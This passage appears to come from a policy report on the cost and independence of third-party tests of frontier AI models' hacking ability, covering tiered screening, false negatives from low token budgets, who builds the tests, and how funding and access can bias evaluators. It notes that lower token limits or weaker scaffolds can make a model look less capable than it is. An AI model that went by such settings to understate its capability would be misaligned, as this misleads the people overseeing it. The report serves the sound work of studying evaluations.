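2. If the model scores above a set level, or its success rate is still rising at the limit, repeat the tasks with a larger budget.
3. If the result is near a threshold that would change a decision, such as whether to add safeguards, run long range attacks and pay experts to examine the records.

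Evaluators already use parts of this procedure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes current and emerging practice among the large developers that belong to the Forum. It suggests a targeted check of the developer's own results may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while a model near one may also need outsiders to apply their own methods.

AISI chooses both which models to test and how to test them. For its July 2026 comparison, it chose two open-weight models that were candidates for the most capable at hacking. It ran them on 70 narrow tests (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*) and separately on ranges.

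The next table estimates the savings for an evaluator that screens 20 new models a year. It assumes eight pass the screen and three of those come near a threshold. The screen's price is based on every attempt using its full 2.5 million tokens, at 85 cents per million. The last tier uses the earlier example of 20 tasks with a billion tokens per attempt, plus 100 hours of expert time at $100 an hour.

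| Tier | Cost per model | Models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tasks, five attempts, 2.5 million tokens | $1,020 | 20 | $20,400 |
| The same tasks with 50 million tokens | $4,800 | 8 | $38,400 |
| 20 long tasks, ten attempts, expert review | $180,000 | 3 | $540,000 |
| Total | | | $598,800 |

Giving all 20 models the second and third sets of tests would cost about $3.7 million, so tiering saves 84%. Nearly all of the saving comes from giving the third set to fewer models. Dropping the screen and giving every model the 50-million-token test would add only $37,200 to the tiered total.

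Most of the risk comes from that small saving, because a low token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. If the screen passed only models with an 80% time horizon of at least an hour, it would have rejected the model whose horizon AISI saw rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget.

A screen can also test the wrong skill. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it in 20 on average. An evaluator that used this outcome as its screen would not have tested Kimi K3 further. Yet Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which UK AISI and CAISI take as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own. Even ten attempts on the range could have missed this, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten about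 35% of the time.

The cost of such a mistake, a false negative, depends on the harm a correct result would have prevented. Suppose the screen wrongly stops 1% of the 12 models it rejects each year, or about one model every eight years. Over that time, the screen saves about $310,000 in second-tier tests, and the evaluator also avoids the $180,000 deep test that the missed model should have had. The screen is therefore worth using only if the preventable harm from one miss averages less than about $490,000. A single serious intrusion could cause more harm than that, and the developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

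It makes more sense to start leading models at the second tier. McFadyen and colleagues found all ten of their models still improving at 50 million tokens, so a rule that continues testing while the success rate is rising would stop few of them at 2.5 million anyway. A cheap screen is more useful for sorting the many smaller or older models. Screening would be safer if evaluators could make reliable forecasts from cheap runs, but they can't yet.

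### Who should build which test

Organisations can also divide the work. Thurnherr and colleagues propose a two-step method for deciding who should develop a test. The first step is to identify which organisations have the skills, money, model access and security clearance it requires. The second is to determine which of them would be fastest and which are independent enough for the risk involved. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, the question is whether a public body could tell if that organisation's test didn't work.

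They apply this to tests of cyber misuse that need no access to a model's inner workings. There are experts both inside and outside government, and most of the necessary information isn't classified. They conclude that governments should fund several third parties, and perhaps also require developers to build tests that others can verify.

This advice fits CTFs better than ranges. Many groups can write a good CTF, but building the Zero Energy range took AISI five months even with outside help. It makes sense to divide the work by comparative advantage, so that each organisation does the tasks for which it gives up the least. AISI might write better CTFs than a university group, but any month its range builders spent on CTFs would delay a range that few others could build. The university group would give up much less by writing the CTFs.

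The Frontier Model Forum sorts outsiders' work by purpose, which largely determines the price. Outsiders may confirm a developer's results, test the same claim with different methods, or add expertise to the developer's own team.

Confirming results by repeating tests is cheap. The Forum says outsiders who do this usually focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating ten CTFs with five attempts each would cost about $500 in tokens at AISI's average price. Checking results with different methods may require a new suite, which would cost $192,000 just to build.

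Repeating a developer's test is cheaper than building a new one, but it can miss more. If the developer set the token limit too low, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same misleading score. The Forum also recommends reviewing a test's design, for example to see whether a CTF measures real attacking skill or only puzzle-solving. This could catch a bad limit without the cost of a new suite, but a review of documents won't find faults that appear only when the test runs. The Forum's members are the developers whose tests would be checked, so they know what the heavier checks cost but also have an interest in the lighter ones.

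### How payment and access can bias an evaluator

An evaluator that relies on a developer for money has a reason to please it, even if the developer never asks for a favourable result. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that third parties who need steady work from AI companies may produce more favourable assessments to keep their customers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that some evaluators take developers' money.

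Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent if it still needs the developer to grant access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't hold Anthropic to account because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors.

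The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to set rules for such cases in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

- The standard asks whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or have a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
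- It rules out control by the developer under test, but doesn't expressly rule out control by a competitor.
- It can't deal with a developer's power to refuse future access.
- It lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The first gap mattered during METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, when one evaluator was discussing a job at Anthropic. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still correctly "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's report, so METR disclosed more than the checklist required.

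Goodfire, one of the firms in OpenAI's pilot for embedded assessments, received an investment in 2025 from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work because of it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.

These examples are good evidence of ties between evaluators and developers, but they don't show that anyone changed a result. Such a change would be hard to detect, because an evaluator could make a model look safer by choosing a lower token limit, a weaker scaffold or fewer attempts, and each choice could pass as an ordinary way to save money. Publishing those settings therefore helps readers spot bias as well as honest error.

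### Disclosure, pooled money and levies

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives unusually exact funding figures for a non-profit evaluator. In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had done no paid evaluations as of November 2026. Transluce also promises to disclose free computing credits in the research that uses them, and bars people with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

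The figures also show that philanthropic funding isn't always free of developers' money. If the donors' wealth is mostly shares in an AI company, a damaging test result could reduce how much they can give. Disclosure lets readers take this into account, but Transluce would still have to replace 38% of its revenue to remove the tie.

Pooling donations weakens the influence of any one donor. A developer that dislikes one project can't easily cancel it without leaving the whole fund. The AI Safety Fund says that it is independent of its funders and that criticising them won't disqualify an applicant. But a pool still depends on the industry's goodwill if developers supply much of the money and can all stop giving.

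A levy would make payment compulsory, with the law setting what each developer owes and a public body choosing the evaluators. In the United States, the supervisor of national banks and the nuclear regulator come close to this, since both recover most of their costs through fees on the companies they oversee. Supporters of embedded evaluation cite bank supervision as a model, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, suggests the idea also draws on the inspectors who work at nuclear plants.

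The levy for hacking tests could be small. On the earlier assumptions, a new range every month ($3.6 million a year) and the 20 long tasks for ten models ($1.7 million) would cost $5.3 million. Split between six developers, that is about $883,000 each, less than half a percent of the $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to invest in evaluation.

Public funding has the same advantage as a levy, since the developer can't cut off funding to an evaluator that criticizes it. But it exposes the evaluator to politics, as seen in the arguments over CAISI's budget and AISI's early access. Taxpayers also bear the cost, although Thurnherr and colleagues say there is a case for making AI companies pay most of it because they gain the most from advanced models.

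No source of funding guarantees access to the models. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a government institute could negotiate access on behalf of smaller evaluators. A university or non-profit would then have less reason to fear that a critical report would end its relationship with a developer. The institute would need enough bargaining power to do this.

### Who would pay for evaluators inside companies

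Some proposals from late 2026 would place outside evaluators permanently at AI companies. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic, which Amodei leads, to giving them the same kind of access as employees. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on advanced AI.

A legal duty to admit evaluators would not by itself decide who pays them. Under Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, Anthropic pays. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture can probably meet that standard while taking Anthropic's money, but a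 small non-profit with only one paying developer could not.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The government would normally pay their wages, unless the law also charged the developers a fee. A team of six at $15,000 per person per month costs $1.08 million a year. If CAISI had to supply a team to each of five developers, wages would total $5.4 million a year, about half its current budget, excluding the cost of building ranges and buying tokens.
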